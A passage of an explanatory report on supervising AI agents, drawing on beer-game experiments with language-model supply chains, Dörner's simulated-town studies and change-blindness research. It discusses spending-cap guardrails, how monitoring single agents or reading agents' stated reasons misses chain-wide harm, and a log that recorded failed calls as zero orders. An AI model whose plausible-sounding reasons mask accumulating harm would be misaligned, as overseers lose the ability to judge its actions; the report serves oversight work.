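Two weeks after the first cut, this gives 60 − 45 − 15 = 0, so the manager should leave the threshold alone. The calculation requires a list of every change that has not yet shown its full effect, with the date of the change, the figure it should affect, the expected size of the effect, and the date it should appear.

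A beer-game player knows how many cases are on the way, but the manager can only estimate what a lower threshold will do. The last date on the list is important because, without it, the manager would find it hard to tell whether a correction has failed or is just late. If the fraud figure is still 60 in week 8, the estimate was wrong, and the manager has good reason to act again.

When a harm is too serious to wait six weeks, the manager can suspend all automatic payments while staff investigate, which stops the loss at once. Shortening the delay is better still, and *Experimental Economics and Supply-Chain Management*, a survey of beer-game experiments, recommends it for supply chains. The refund team could do this by investigating a sample of yesterday's payments instead of waiting for the parcels.

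A list in a forgotten document will probably achieve little, since the written instruction had so little effect on β. Software could do the subtraction and show the remaining gap next to the fraud figure, or prompt for the pending changes before it accepts a new threshold. There is some evidence that display matters. *Decisional Guidance to Promote Motivation in Supply Chain Decision Making* (Haines and Hodges, 2024) found that showing players their inventory and incoming orders significantly affected performance in a version of the beer game. It also warns that distributing information among all participants is likely to overload them, which is a reason to keep the list short.

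The whole team should share one list of changes. Sterman doubted that managers in real firms forget their own orders. He thought the trouble arises when many people each know only part of the supply line. At the refund desk, one person may lower the threshold on Monday, another may rewrite the agents' instructions on Wednesday, and a third may see on Friday that the fraud figure hasn't changed and conclude that nobody has done anything.

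## Chains of AI agents with delays between them

A company could try to avoid human overcorrection by letting AI agents place the orders. Researchers have tested this in the beer game and similar simulations, with language models placing every order unsupervised. The results are evidence about AI agents, though only in a microworld. They show what a supervisor of such a chain would face, but not how well people would cope.

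### Language models in all four roles

In 2026 researchers had language models play a supply-chain game, with a separate agent as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. All four agents ran the same model, and each saw its own stock and backlog and its latest order and delivery. The researchers compared the agents' costs with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played the game in twelve teams.

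The student teams' costs over 20 weeks averaged $3,207, excluding one team whose costs passed $200,000. GPT-5 mini averaged $2,142 with no special preparation, and a small Qwen model averaged $728. (The researchers call it Qwen-3 4B in their text and Qwen2.5 3B in their table of 20-week results.) The Qwen model had its lowest average cost, $652, when it was given a spending limit and a current figure for customer demand. This was about 80 percent below the students' average.

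The students' average is a weak benchmark because four of the eleven remaining teams raised it by spending between $4,700 and $8,800. The median team spent $1,735, less than GPT-5 mini spent without help. The Qwen result is stronger, since even the best student team spent $696.

Older models did far worse. GPT-4o mini averaged $7,093 and Llama 3.3 70B $11,743, while the newer Llama 4 Maverick 17B averaged $2,080.

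The averages also hide large differences between repeated runs. The researchers played a 25-week version 30 times with each model, keeping the customers' purchases, the instructions and the settings the same.

| Model in all four roles | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | $4,026 | $8,912 | 52% |
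| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B with a spending limit | about $1,240 | about $1,570 | 12% |
| Qwen-3 4B after extra training | $952 | $1,353 | 13% |

With GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Maverick, the worst game cost more than twice the average, although nothing about the task had changed.

### How a small difference grows

The ordinary bullwhip effect compares the orders of different weeks within one game. Agent bullwhip compares the same week across repeated games:

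σ²(k, t) = variance, across runs, of the order that company k places in week t

Agent bullwhip occurs when this variance between runs grows from each company to the next one further from the customer, or from one week to the next within a company. In the 30 games with Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders in week 15 hardly differed between runs. The wholesaler's orders differed more, and the distributor's and factory's orders differed most.

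Orders can vary because customers buy different amounts or because the agents decide differently in the same situation. Decision bullwhip is the increase in the second kind of variation along the chain. To isolate it, the researchers had customers buy exactly four cases every week. The agents' orders still varied, mostly far from the customer and late in the game.

The researchers' mathematical analysis of a simplified chain shows how this happens. Suppose each company moves its demand forecast a fifth of the way towards the latest order it receives. It keeps enough beer, in stock and on the way, to cover three weeks of forecast demand, because delivery takes two weeks and it must wait a week before ordering again. In one run, the retailer orders one case more than in another, for no particular reason.

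The wholesaler's forecast rises by 0.2 cases and its target by 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, so it orders 1.6 extra cases, one to replace what it ships and 0.6 to raise its stock. The distributor multiplies that increase by 1.6 and orders 2.6 extra cases, and the factory orders 4.1. The retailer now has one case too many and orders one fewer the next week. That cut also grows along the chain, until the factory orders about five fewer cases than it otherwise would have.

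If delivery takes four weeks instead of two, each company's target covers five weeks. Each company then doubles the difference, and the retailer's one extra case becomes eight at the factory.

In this example, a difference can grow even though every company counts its whole supply line, which Sterman found that human players neglected. Such neglect would make the swings larger. A language model may also introduce a new small difference at every company each week, and each difference changes the stock on which the next decision depends. The agents did not become steadier as they made more decisions, even when they received feedback on their costs.

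### Why a majority vote did not help

A common way to make a language model's answers more consistent is to ask it the same question several times and take the most frequent answer. The researchers tried this with 10 answers for each order and then with 100, but the large differences between runs remained.

Their explanation is that the models had no settled rule for ordering. The models overreacted to backlogs and neglected beer in transit, so further answers repeated the same poor reasoning. This explains the high costs better than it explains the differences between runs. With customer demand fixed, nothing in the game itself is random, so a model that always applied the same bad rule would play 30 identical games. The winning answer must therefore have differed between runs at least occasionally, even with 100 votes, and the chain amplified the remaining differences.

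### What spending limits and training changed

One remedy was a guardrail, a fixed, software-enforced limit on what an agent may do. The researchers capped the agents' total spending at twice total customer demand. In the 20-week game, the cap cut average costs by 25 percent for GPT-5 mini, 39 percent for GPT-4o mini and 41 percent for Llama 4 Maverick, but by only 3 percent for the small Qwen model, which was already doing well. In the longer game, it cut Qwen-3 4B's highest cost by 45 percent and its average by 22 percent.

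A company can apply the limit to a model it rents, because doing so requires no access to the model's internals. But the researchers set the limit using total customer demand, which a real company would not know in advance. A limit based on last year's sales could stop the agents from meeting a real surge in demand.

The other remedy was reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself. Qwen-3 4B played groups of simulated games with randomly varying demand. Training then made it more likely to repeat orders that were followed by lower costs than in the group's other games. The test used the customer demand from Sterman's game. The trained model had a lower average cost than the model with a spending limit and about the same relative variation. Adding the limit to the trained model helped little.

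This training pooled the experience of all four roles in one model. When the researchers trained a separate model for each role on that role's costs, the chain did worse than with no training. The successful version also scored each order by the later costs of the company that placed it, so the pooling itself probably mattered. A firm that trains only its own agent, on its own results, could make the whole chain less stable.

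### A storm warning that raised costs

News about the future can also disrupt a chain of agents. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* reports a test with four recent models in a chain of a retailer, a wholesaler, an importer and an overseas factory. Customers bought four units a day on average, and the importer's supplies came through a port. On day 11 all four agents read that a typhoon had a 50 percent chance of closing the port for about three days. On day 15 an update raised the chance to 70 percent or lowered it to 30. The port closed on day 17 in half of the scenarios, weighted by probability.

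At 4 units a day, a three-day closure holds up 12 units, so a 50 percent chance of closure means an expected shortfall of 6. The best benchmark was a simple ordering rule under which only the importer stocked up, by half the expected shortfall. The warning lowered that rule's average cost but raised the average cost of every chain that a language model ran.

| Who placed the orders | Extra units ordered, days 11–15, when the risk rose | Average change in cost due to the warning | Share of the supply line counted |
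|---|---|---|---|
| Rule covering half the expected shortfall | 7.0 | −7.8 | 100% |
| Rule covering the whole expected shortfall | 14.0 | −2.0 | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 12.5 | +17.0 | 69–90% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 25.7 | +26.3 | 47–80% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46.8 | +61.9 | 52–84% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 33.1 | +169.4 | 27% at most |

The extra units are totals for all four companies. The rules' totals exceed the importer's own buffer because the factory also raised its production. For comparison, the chain cost about 593 under the benchmark rule over the 40 days when no storm closed the port.

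Part of the over-ordering came from companies that the port does not supply directly. In the Opus chain, the retailer ordered 5.8 extra units and the wholesaler 9.9. The chain then paid to hold extra stock at all four companies. Stocking up near the customer can also drain the importer's stock, and the importer is the one company the closure cuts off. This happened when every company used the benchmark rule. In simulations of 1,000 patterns of customer demand, covering the whole expected shortfall at the importer alone roughly broke even, but doing so at all four companies added 62.8 to the cost.

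Timing also mattered. Orders took four days to arrive, so the importer had to place its orders by day 12 for them to get through before the closure. Sonnet's agents placed only 27 percent of their extra orders by then. From day 16 to day 19 they ordered 30.8 units more than they had in the same closure without a warning, while the other three models ordered less. After reopening, the port let through at most five units a day, so Sonnet's importer could not fill the wholesaler's orders and its backlog tripled. This helps explain why Sonnet's chain lost more than Opus's even though it had ordered less during the warning. Benchmark rules that ordered as much extra as Sonnet's chain during the warning lost only 23 to 37.

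The evidence is strongest for Opus and Sonnet, whose costs rose on all ten patterns of customer demand. The increases for Terra and Sol could be due to chance. All four models ran at a low reasoning setting, and a higher one might have produced better orders.

These models did much better without a storm. Orders then varied less than customer demand at every company, so there was no bullwhip effect. Terra's chain cost only 4 percent more than one run by the benchmark rule, while a chain run by a rule based on the behaviour of Sterman's players cost more than twice as much as the benchmark. The agents' instructions helped them by giving the range of customer demand and the number of units on the way.

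### Supply lines, shared information and newer models

*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 in the beer game. All four models reacted less to beer on its way than to beer in stock. In the typhoon experiment, three of the four models counted more of the supply line than Sterman's players, who counted 34 percent on average, but none counted all of it. Sonnet's retailer and factory even ordered slightly more when more was already on the way.

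Jiang and colleagues also replaced a single agent with a stronger model, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.1. When the stronger agent was the wholesaler, distributor or factory and saw only its own figures, its own costs fell but the chain's total cost rose. A manager who looked only at that company's costs would have judged the upgrade a success.

When the same model filled all four roles, letting every agent see all the stocks and backlogs cut total costs by 9 percent for GPT-4.1 and 27 percent for GPT-5, with the two DeepSeek models in between. Some of the saving may come from a difference in instructions. Agents with the shared figures were told to make the best decisions for the whole system, while the others were told to rely only on their own state. Even with the shared figures, all four models underweighted the supply line.

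Other results on shared information are mixed. In *AIM-Bench*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025) found the bullwhip effect in all five of the older models they tested. Sharing information about the other companies reduced one measure of the effect from 13.78 to 4.45 for Qwen-2.5-72B, but GPT-4o began to copy its partners' orders.

In the Georgia Tech comparison, the current figure for customer demand lowered costs for every model that received it, by 18 percent for GPT-5 mini. A five-week history with an analysis of volatility helped GPT-4o mini much more, but more advanced models did worse with the history than with the current figure. Figures on stock and beer in transit helped little and often made the swings larger. A supervisor therefore can't assume that an agent will do better with more data, and should test each addition on the whole chain.

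Newer models can have these problems too. In *MANGO Arena*, Amar (2026) adapted a classroom factory game for three small models: GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash. All three models' orders varied far more than customer demand. A textbook ordering rule also produced large swings in this game, but DeepSeek's were larger at every company. Luna and DeepSeek often ordered nothing for a while and then placed a large order, although ordering in bulk saved them no money.

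*EnterpriseBench* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) puts a model only in the retailer's role and uses fixed rules to run the other companies. With plain step-by-step prompting, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had costs of about 46,700, compared with about 25,400 for the older DeepSeek-V3. This comparison deserves little weight because five of the seven ways of running the newer model produced the same rounded cost, which may indicate a fault in the test.

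### What a supervisor should check

A supervisor experiences one run at a time, so the average over many runs is a poor guide to what may happen in any one of them. If one run in 20 goes badly wrong, a team that tries the chain three times has an 86 percent chance of seeing no bad run, and a team that tries it 30 times still has a 21 percent chance. The team should look at the worst runs as well as the average before deployment, and it should repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model.

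Checking each agent separately can also miss the problem. Amar ran a game with GPT-6 Luna twice, with identical customer demand and no technical failures, and divided the variance of each company's orders by the variance of customer demand. The retailer's ratio was 11.0 in one run and 13.6 in the other, so a person watching the retailer would have noticed little difference. The ratio for the supplier at the far end of the chain was 8.0 and 134.2 in the same two runs. Customers would not have reported a problem either, because every model filled at least 94 percent of their orders in every game.

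The reasons agents give for their orders provide little warning of harm. On the first day of the typhoon warning, Sonnet's retailer explained that a possible closure justified ordering slightly more than usual. That sounds prudent, and each order was only a little too large. The 33.1 extra units came from four companies over five days, or about 1.7 units per order. The harm was visible only in the combined orders and the importer's empty warehouse.

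Limits on single actions also fall short here. A supervisor should normally set them, because they take little effort and stop the extreme orders that cause some of the worst runs. But a limit loose enough for ordinary business would not have blocked an extra 1.7 units. The supervisor also needs a limit on the total, such as the extra stock that the four companies together may order in response to one warning.

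The records must distinguish a decision from a missing answer. In Amar's first round of games, 22 of DeepSeek's 288 calls failed, and the software recorded each failure as an order of zero, so anyone reading the log would have thought the agent had chosen not to order. These zeros made the swings look larger, and in a working business they would have left a company without new stock.

### Agent chains outside supply

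None of these experiments tested other kinds of agent chain, but by the same arithmetic, differences can grow wherever each agent passes on a quantity, adjusts it to meet a target, and learns the result late.

Suppose a software company uses a planning agent to hand tasks to coding agents, which send their work to a testing agent. Test results take two days. If the planning agent ignores its supply line and treats every task without a result as undone, it will hand out the same tasks again, and the testing agent will receive twice the work and take even longer. A list of tasks under way would help if the software used it to block duplicates. Showing the list to the planning agent may not be enough, since the ordering experiments suggest that an agent may still give it too little weight.

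The comparison with the beer game is weaker for agents that pass along documents, such as a research agent that sends notes to a writing agent. An early error can still spread, but there is no stock to overcorrect, and the writing agent can reject bad notes, whereas companies in the beer game must accept every order. Being able to ask questions may also help. However, Amar's agents could send each other messages, which they mostly used to share orders, stocks and forecasts, but the swings still grew.

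A supervisor can measure the problem by running the same starting case through a test copy of the chain 30 times and comparing the variation in the first agent's output with the variation in the last agent's. The test copy has to include the delays and the effects of earlier decisions, because small differences can't build up in a chain that starts afresh at every step.

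## Side effects and the errors of people who ran simulated towns

A supervisor who judges stocks correctly and waits out delays can still do harm, because most instructions change more than one quantity. The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner studied this problem by asking people to run a simulated region or town.

### Tanaland and Lohhausen

Participants in Tanaland, a simulated farming region in Africa, had dictatorial powers and the goal of improving the people's wellbeing. *The Logic of Failure* (2011), a summary of Dörner's book of that name, reports that they could review their policies six times over ten simulated years. They typically began with artificial fertiliser and better medical care. The food supply improved, more children were born and fewer people died. The first three sessions went well, but famine typically broke out in the 88th month.

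A hypothetical example shows why the early sessions gave so little warning. Suppose fertiliser produces a one-time 50 percent increase in the harvest, and medical care lets the population grow by 6 percent a year. After five years, food per person is still 12 percent above its old level, so the policy looks like a success. After seven years the gain is gone, and food per person keeps falling.

Lohhausen was a small simulated town with a watch factory. Each of 48 participants served as its mayor for 120 simulated months, over eight sessions. *Lohhausen* (Funke, 2010) reproduces the experimenter's manual. One table in the program had room for 504 figures, 28 for each of 18 occupational groups. The mayor could change wages, working hours, pensions, taxes, rents, interest rates and the price of the watches, but could not directly change how satisfied people were or how many moved away. A new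 interest rate applied at once, while an extension to the bank took a year.

The mayor could also hire consultants for the bank for 500,000 marks. In their letter, they recommended higher pay for the managers, lower interest on savings and more short-term speculation. The advice concerned only the bank, although the savers who would earn less interest were residents of the town.

The mayors received no list of possible measures. They heard about many problems, large and small, such as youth unemployment, poor transport links and a swimming pool that needed new tiles, and had to decide for themselves what mattered. Some did quite well, while others ended up with a town in decline and blamed its residents.

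### From new wells to bare pasture

A later microworld, MORO, gives an easily followed chain of side effects. Participants advise a tribe of about 500 semi-nomads who live on millet and cattle at the southern edge of the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. Dörner and Güss describe a team that read about two problems, a water shortage and a growing number of tsetse flies, which carry a disease that kills cattle. Without discussing goals or strategy, the team drilled deep wells and hired a company to spray insecticide.

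Both measures worked, and the herd grew because thirst and disease no longer limited it. The only limit left was the pasture, which the team had not considered. The cattle ate all the grass and destroyed the vegetation beyond recovery. The number of cattle, the obvious indicator of success, kept rising until shortly before the collapse.

Another team made nearly the opposite mistake with the same flies. After a year of spraying, the fly count had barely changed, from about 30,000 to 30,500, so the team concluded that the insecticide was useless and stopped buying it. But the spraying had been limiting the fly population, which then rose, with catastrophic results for the cattle.

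The refund team could make either mistake. Suppose 150 of its 400 daily requests are for less than $30, with an average of $20, and the agents start paying these without checking. If customers notice and small claims grow by 10 percent a week, after ten weeks there are 389 a day, and their daily cost has risen from $3,000 to almost $7,800. The backlog stays short because the agents pay these claims immediately. The refund team would make the second team's mistake if it abolished a fraud check because fraud had stayed level for a year.

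### Seven patterns, from setting goals to checking results

Dörner and Güss arrange the 24 errors they describe by the steps of problem solving: noticing the problem, setting goals, gathering information, predicting, planning and acting, and evaluating the outcome. Most of the patterns Dörner had found earlier fit this order.

People often acted without working out their goals. The goals in such tasks are usually comparatives, such as a "more liveable" town, which don't specify what to do. In *Denken und Handeln in Unbestimmtheit und Komplexität* ("Thinking and Acting in Uncertainty and Complexity"), a lecture on the Lohhausen results, Dörner (1983) described mayors who worked like a repair service, taking up whichever problem was most conspicuous and dropping it as soon as a more conspicuous one appeared. He measured this by correlating the areas in which a mayor made decisions from one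 session to the next. The correlations were fairly high for good mayors and low for poor ones.

While gathering information, people retreated into details they could manage. Some groups with three hours to run MORO spent 90 minutes on analysis before making any decision. In CHOCO FINE, a simulated chocolate company with more than 1,000 variables, many participants copied out tables and did calculations. Dörner and Güss suspect that participants found this comforting because they knew how to copy a table but not how to run the company. People can also retreat into a detail while acting. One participant in the firefighting game WinFire sent trucks and helicopters to a single fire while two other fires spread towards the cities.

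Predictions went wrong when people treated each problem on its own. A MORO team reasoned that 1,000 cattle growing at 25 percent a year would produce 250 calves, more than the 150 animals the tribe slaughtered, so it sold the rest of the herd for a lot of money. But young cattle do not breed, sleeping sickness kills some of the adults, and a growing tribe eats more beef. The herd shrank, and the team had to buy cattle expensively to get back to the roughly 2,800 it needed.

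Ignoring side effects, as with the wells, is a planning failure. Dörner and Güss attribute it to time pressure and the relief that quick action brings.

Other people jumped between topics. Dörner's diagram of two typical participants shows one staying with a subject, going into detail and returning to the main question, while the other moves on before settling anything. The list of 24 errors has no separate entry for jumping between topics, but it includes the opposite error, fixing on a single fire.

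Issuing orders without checking the results is an error in the last step, evaluation. Dörner and Güss call it "ballistic action", because nobody can steer a cannonball after firing it. One MORO team spent heavily on nutrition specialists to change what the tribe ate, and then never checked the effect. The campaign had reduced how much beef the tribe ate, so the team could have sold more cattle, but it had already turned to other problems.

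Finally, some people turned to drastic measures when they failed. One CHOCO FINE team discussed abandoning milk chocolate altogether after sales dipped slightly. Some of Dörner's earlier participants turned a village into a forced-labour camp surrounded by barbed wire. When factory output fell, others threatened to execute workers for "sabotage" or dismissed them in large numbers as punishment. One person, on hearing of a famine, said the population would have to "tighten their belts and suffer for their grandchildren". Other participants avoided the task. They developed headaches, forgot appointments, or preferred to discuss the purpose of the experiment.

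### What separated good mayors from poor ones

At the start, successful and unsuccessful mayors asked similar questions. As the game went on, the successful ones asked fewer but more detailed questions. They also tended to repeat the answers in their own words. A successful mayor who was told that 353 apprentices had no training place might say, "So 353 school leavers without a place." Successful mayors also stopped more often to examine their own strategy.

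Good mayors made more decisions than poor ones, both in total and for each aim. To relieve a housing shortage, for instance, they might combine building measures with financial ones. They tended to make their decisions together at the end of a session, whereas poor mayors made isolated decisions throughout it. Good mayors therefore worked on several problems at once but kept the measures for each one connected.

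According to Dörner, intelligence and previous education did not explain who succeeded, nor did whether a person had studied science or the humanities. The low correlations between intelligence test scores and performance became the study's best-known result. The study also compared kinds of training, but their effects were much less striking.

The correlation between intelligence and success in Lohhausen may be low because the measure of success was unreliable, since each mayor governed the town only once and had no precisely defined goal. Intelligence may also matter more in other simulations, as Strohhecker's factory results suggest. The Lohhausen finding suggests that a high test score does not protect a person from these errors, but not that a company can ignore ability when it hires supervisors.

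Dörner thought good mayors were better at finding analogies. Someone who has never managed an economy can picture money as water moving between tanks, which gives them some idea of what to ask. Bad mayors often complained that they couldn't think of anything.

### How failure leads to further errors

To explain the jumping between topics, Dörner assumed that a person's intentions compete for attention. Each has a selection pressure, and the person works on the one with the highest pressure:

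pressure = the smaller of w / (1 + e^(−a(t − T))) and w / (1 + e^(−b(T − t)))

Here w is the importance of the intention, t is the present time and T is the deadline. The numbers a and b determine how steeply the pressure rises before the deadline and falls after it. Both numbers depend on how effective the person expects to be.

Suppose a mayor rates the housing shortage 10 in importance, with a deadline in three months, and the swimming pool tiles 4, with a deadline today. With a and b both at 1, the pressure is about 0.5 for housing and 2 for the tiles, so the mayor works on the tiles even though housing matters more.

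When an attempt fails, the pressure behind that intention drops and another intention may take over. Dörner reported that changing only the simulated person's expected effectiveness made the model behave very differently. When the value was high, the simulated person dealt with intentions calmly, but when it was low, they jumped between intentions or got stuck on unimportant details. Dörner set the relative frequency of what he called emergency reactions at one minus the expected effectiveness, so these reactions become more common as expectations fall. In this theory, people who still expect some success tend to become aggressive, while those who expect very little tend to flee or give up.

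A computer running the model produced behaviour that looked human, but Dörner left open whether it could predict what a real person would do. In a similar later theory, Dörner and Güss argue that people commit most of these errors to protect their feeling of competence, since copying a table or punishing a failing product brings relief even when it makes matters worse. They inferred these motives from watching people play and did not measure them.

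If the theory is right, a supervisor is most likely to make these errors just after something goes wrong. A company could then gain more from having someone calm give a second opinion during an incident than from selecting unusually clever supervisors.

### Were the patterns read off after the event?

Lohhausen had only 48 participants, and Dörner compared the most successful with the least successful, which makes differences look larger than they are across the whole group. Researchers who already know who failed can also easily find something in the recordings that seems to explain it. Jumping between topics may ruin a town, but it may also be a result of failure, because a mayor whose town is already failing has more crises to deal with. Good and poor mayors asked similar questions at first and differed only later, which fits either explanation. The study is also hard to repeat. Funke,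 who preserved the program from a fading 1978 printout, could not say whether anyone would be able to run the experiment again.

Dörner and Güss try to avoid hindsight by observing people during the simulations instead of starting from a disaster and looking for its causes. They also drew on far more people: 75 managers, 535 students from five countries who played WinFire, and 114 students who played MORO. Their approach answers the complaint about small samples better than the one about hindsight. The same two researchers observed the behaviour and named the errors, and they give one example of each error without reporting how often any occurred. In some cases, such as the wells, they call the decision an error partly because of the later disaster.

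Studies that connect errors with results provide better evidence. Güss and colleagues (2015), in *Strategies, tactics, and errors*, found that errors in WinFire predicted poor performance and became less common over time. Güss and Hermida (2024), in *Some evidence for the effectiveness of a brief error management training*, had 76 people play CHOCO FINE and 99 play WinFire. Half of each group received a short training on 16 frequent errors, and they performed better than the untrained half in both simulations. The errors are therefore unlikely to be merely after-the-fact explanations for poor performance, although the comparison cannot show which of the 16 mattered.

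### Matching errors in overseeing AI agents

The table applies the patterns to the refund team and adds the mistake of the team that stopped spraying. "Analogy" marks a pairing that extends a microworld result to AI agents without a direct test.

| What people did in microworlds | Matching error in overseeing AI agents | Seen with AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Acted without clear goals | Rewriting the agents' instructions after each complaint, without deciding how much fraud to accept for faster refunds | Analogy |
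| Retreated into one detail | Polishing the wording of replies while wrongful refusals increase | Analogy |
| Treated problems singly | Upgrading one agent and checking only that agent's results | In part: in simulations by Jiang and colleagues, a stronger agent could cut its own costs but raise the whole chain's |
| Stopped a measure that seemed to do nothing | Removing a fraud check because fraud has stayed level | Analogy |
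| Ignored side effects | Paying small claims unchecked, which attracts more of them | Analogy |
| Jumped between topics | Working on fraud on Monday, tone on Tuesday and speed on Wednesday, and finishing none of them | Analogy |
| Issued orders without checking | Changing an instruction and never verifying that the agents follow it | Mixed: software developers watched their agents little in real time, but reviewed the finished work |
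| Grew drastic after failure | Switching off every agent, or replacing all the instructions, after one bad case | In part: Parakh and Feigh's players changed strategy more after a bad game than after a good one |

Even the partial matches do not show the full error. Jiang and colleagues' chains had no human supervisor, so their result shows the harm that a narrow check would miss, but not that a person would check so narrowly. Parakh and Feigh's players were taking advice, not supervising, and changing strategy after a defeat is often sensible. User studies of agent oversight test these pairings more directly.

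Giving orders without checking on them is probably more dangerous with AI agents than it was in Lohhausen. The experimenter there entered the mayor's order into the program, so a mayor who set a wage at 1,800 marks got that wage and could be wrong only about its effects. An AI agent may misread an instruction or apply it only in some cases. The refund team therefore has to check whether the agents are following the new rule before it can judge whether the rule works. Otherwise, if it sees no improvement, it may abandon a good rule that the agents never applied.

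Drastic action is harder to classify. A team that switches off its agents after a serious failure may be panicking, or may be stopping a loss it does not yet understand. Dörner and Güss warn that lists of errors can mislead, because the same behaviour is a mistake in one situation and correct in another. They advise people to ask themselves why they are about to act, and to be cautious if the main purpose is to feel competent. A shutdown passes that test if the team can name the harm it prevents and say what they will find out before restarting.

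The Lohhausen program had a tool that could help with side effects. The experimenter could set a limit for a figure, such as a minimum of 700 marks for the grocers' earnings, and the simulation stopped as soon as the figure crossed it. Orders could also be conditional. In one of the manual's examples, the town pays the watch factory 100,000 marks a month for as long as the factory's capital is below a certain level.

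The refund team could write its $30 rule in the same way. The agents would pay small claims unchecked only while the backlog is above 500, and would return to normal checks if small claims exceeded 180 a day. If small claims grew 10 percent a week from 150 a day, that limit would end the unchecked payments after two weeks instead of ten. But a limit protects only against a side effect that somebody has thought of, and the team that drilled the wells would not have set one for grass. Before changing a rule, the refund team could ask a colleague who did not propose it which other figures might change, and then track those as well as the backlog.

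## Noticing slow change and silent loss of reliability

Tracking more figures helps only if somebody notices when they change. A supervisor might see the refund agents slowly getting worse, as one sees a room getting dark, or infer it from noisy signals, such as a run of complaints. Someone who works with the agents every day might also judge that they have become less reliable. Psychologists have studied these three tasks in separate experiments, and people fail at them for different reasons.

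### Seeing a gradual change

People notice almost any sudden change in a picture. Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000), in *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, showed nine people photographs that each switched abruptly to an altered version. The viewers found 97 percent of the objects that appeared or disappeared and 92 percent of those that changed colour.

Other viewers saw the same alterations as a smooth fade lasting 12 seconds. They knew that something would change and were searching for it. Another group saw the original, then a blank screen for a quarter of a second, then the altered version. To measure lucky guesses, the researchers also showed some people only one version and asked where a change was likely.

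| Type of change | Instant | 12-second fade | Across a blank screen | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object appears or disappears | 97% | 64% | 57% | 16% |
| Object changes colour | 92% | 31% | 41% | 20% |

People who watched the colour fades did only modestly better than people who were guessing. Larger changes were not reliably easier to find than smaller ones.

A sudden change produces a flicker that draws the eye, while a fade produces a weaker signal, visible mainly to someone who is already looking at the right spot. Simons and colleagues suspect that people also rely too much on the flicker and don't memorise the picture because they expect any change to catch their attention. People who knew that a blank screen was coming had to memorise the picture, which may be why they found more of the colour changes. One participant in a pilot study thought of memorising the picture herself.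 She studied it at the start of the film, shut her eyes until the end, and compared what she saw with what she remembered.

Detection can fall much further when people do not know that a change might be slow. *A novel, semi-automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli* (Frey, Koenig and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which online participants watched 20-second cartoons. In each cartoon, a large central object, such as a car, gradually changed colour over 16 seconds, while one to three smaller things changed quickly. Participants were told to look for changes, but not that some could be slow. In the first experiment, 923 people watched one cartoon each and reported 12 percent of the slow changes and 44 percent of the quick ones.

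The researchers then picked six cartoons whose slow change nobody had reported, and showed five of them to each of 132 new participants. In the two versions of this experiment, people reported 0.7 and 0.4 percent of the slow changes. Most people noticed the same colour changes when they happened quickly, so the colours were easy enough to tell apart. When the quick changes were removed, people still reported only 2.3 percent of the slow ones, so distraction was not the main cause. The figures below 1 percent come from cartoons chosen for being hard, so the 12 percent from the first experiment is a better guide to slow changes in general.

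### Perception pulled towards the recent past

A slow change may be hard to see because people partly see what was there a moment ago. Frey and Whitney (2026), in *Slow change blindness from serial dependence*, tested this with a film of a cartoon couch whose colour drifted around the colour wheel for up to 40 seconds. The film stopped at a random moment, and each viewer picked the couch's current colour from a wheel.

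In the experiment that kept the couch on screen during the question, 198 people chose colours that were on average 18 degrees behind the true one on a 360-degree colour wheel. About 78 percent had not noticed any change in the couch. Those who watched for the full 40 seconds typically chose the colour the couch had been about 27 seconds earlier.

The error grew as the couch moved further from its starting colour, whereas a simple delay in perception would have kept it the same size throughout. Frey and Whitney explain this by serial dependence, a tendency to blend what the eye receives now with what it received recently. Blending is usually helpful, because couches rarely change colour and the light in a room often does. During a slow change, however, each moment resembles the one before, so blending hides the change.

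Serial dependence is weaker between different objects, so the researchers tested the explanation in another experiment by replacing the couch with a boat of the same colour just as the question appeared. The average error shrank to about 6 degrees. Twelve people judged the couch repeatedly in the laboratory, so they knew its colour could change, but they still chose colours from the past more often than not.

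These experiments tested vision, so they apply to AI supervision by analogy. The team can record a weekly error rate, so nobody has to perceive its drift. The analogy is closer for things people judge by impression, such as the tone of an agent's replies. Someone who reads a few replies every day may miss a drift that would be obvious to a colleague returning from six months' leave. The team can get some of the same benefit by saving replies from the launch month and reading them next to today's, much as the participant who shut her eyes compared the end of the film with its beginning.

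### Inferring a change from noisy signals

Most signs of trouble at a refund desk are ambiguous. Two complaints in one morning may mean that the agents have changed, or they may be chance. How much weight they deserve depends on how often complaints arrive when the agents are working properly and how often the agents change. System neglect is the tendency to underweight these two rates.

Li, Massey and Wu (2025), in *Learning to detect change*, studied how 240 students detect change using two simulated bins, one with mostly red balls and the other with mostly blue. The computer first draws from the red bin, and before each draw there is a fixed chance that it switches permanently to the blue bin. After each ball, the student states the probability that the switch has happened. The study used 12 systems, combining three levels of signal precision with four chances of switching. Each student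 played 20 rounds of ten draws in one system and knew all of its probabilities.

Suppose the first two balls are blue. In a noisy, stable system, blue balls make up 40 percent of the red bin and 60 percent of the blue bin, and the chance of a switch before each draw is 5 percent. In a precise, unstable system, the bins hold 10 and 90 percent blue balls, and the chance of a switch is 20 percent. Three histories could have produced the two blue balls:

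| History | Noisy, stable system | Precise, unstable system |
|---|---|---|
| Switch before the first draw | 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.0180 | 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.1620 |
| Switch before the second draw | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.0114 | 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0144 |
| No switch | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.1444 | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0064 |
| Probability of a switch | 0.0294 ÷ 0.1738 = 17% | 0.1764 ÷ 0.1828 = 96% |

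Li and colleagues report 92 percent for the precise system, but their formula gives that answer only if the chance of a switch is 10 percent. The same two balls justify very different beliefs in the two systems, so a student who answers 60 percent in both overreacts badly in the first and underreacts in the second.

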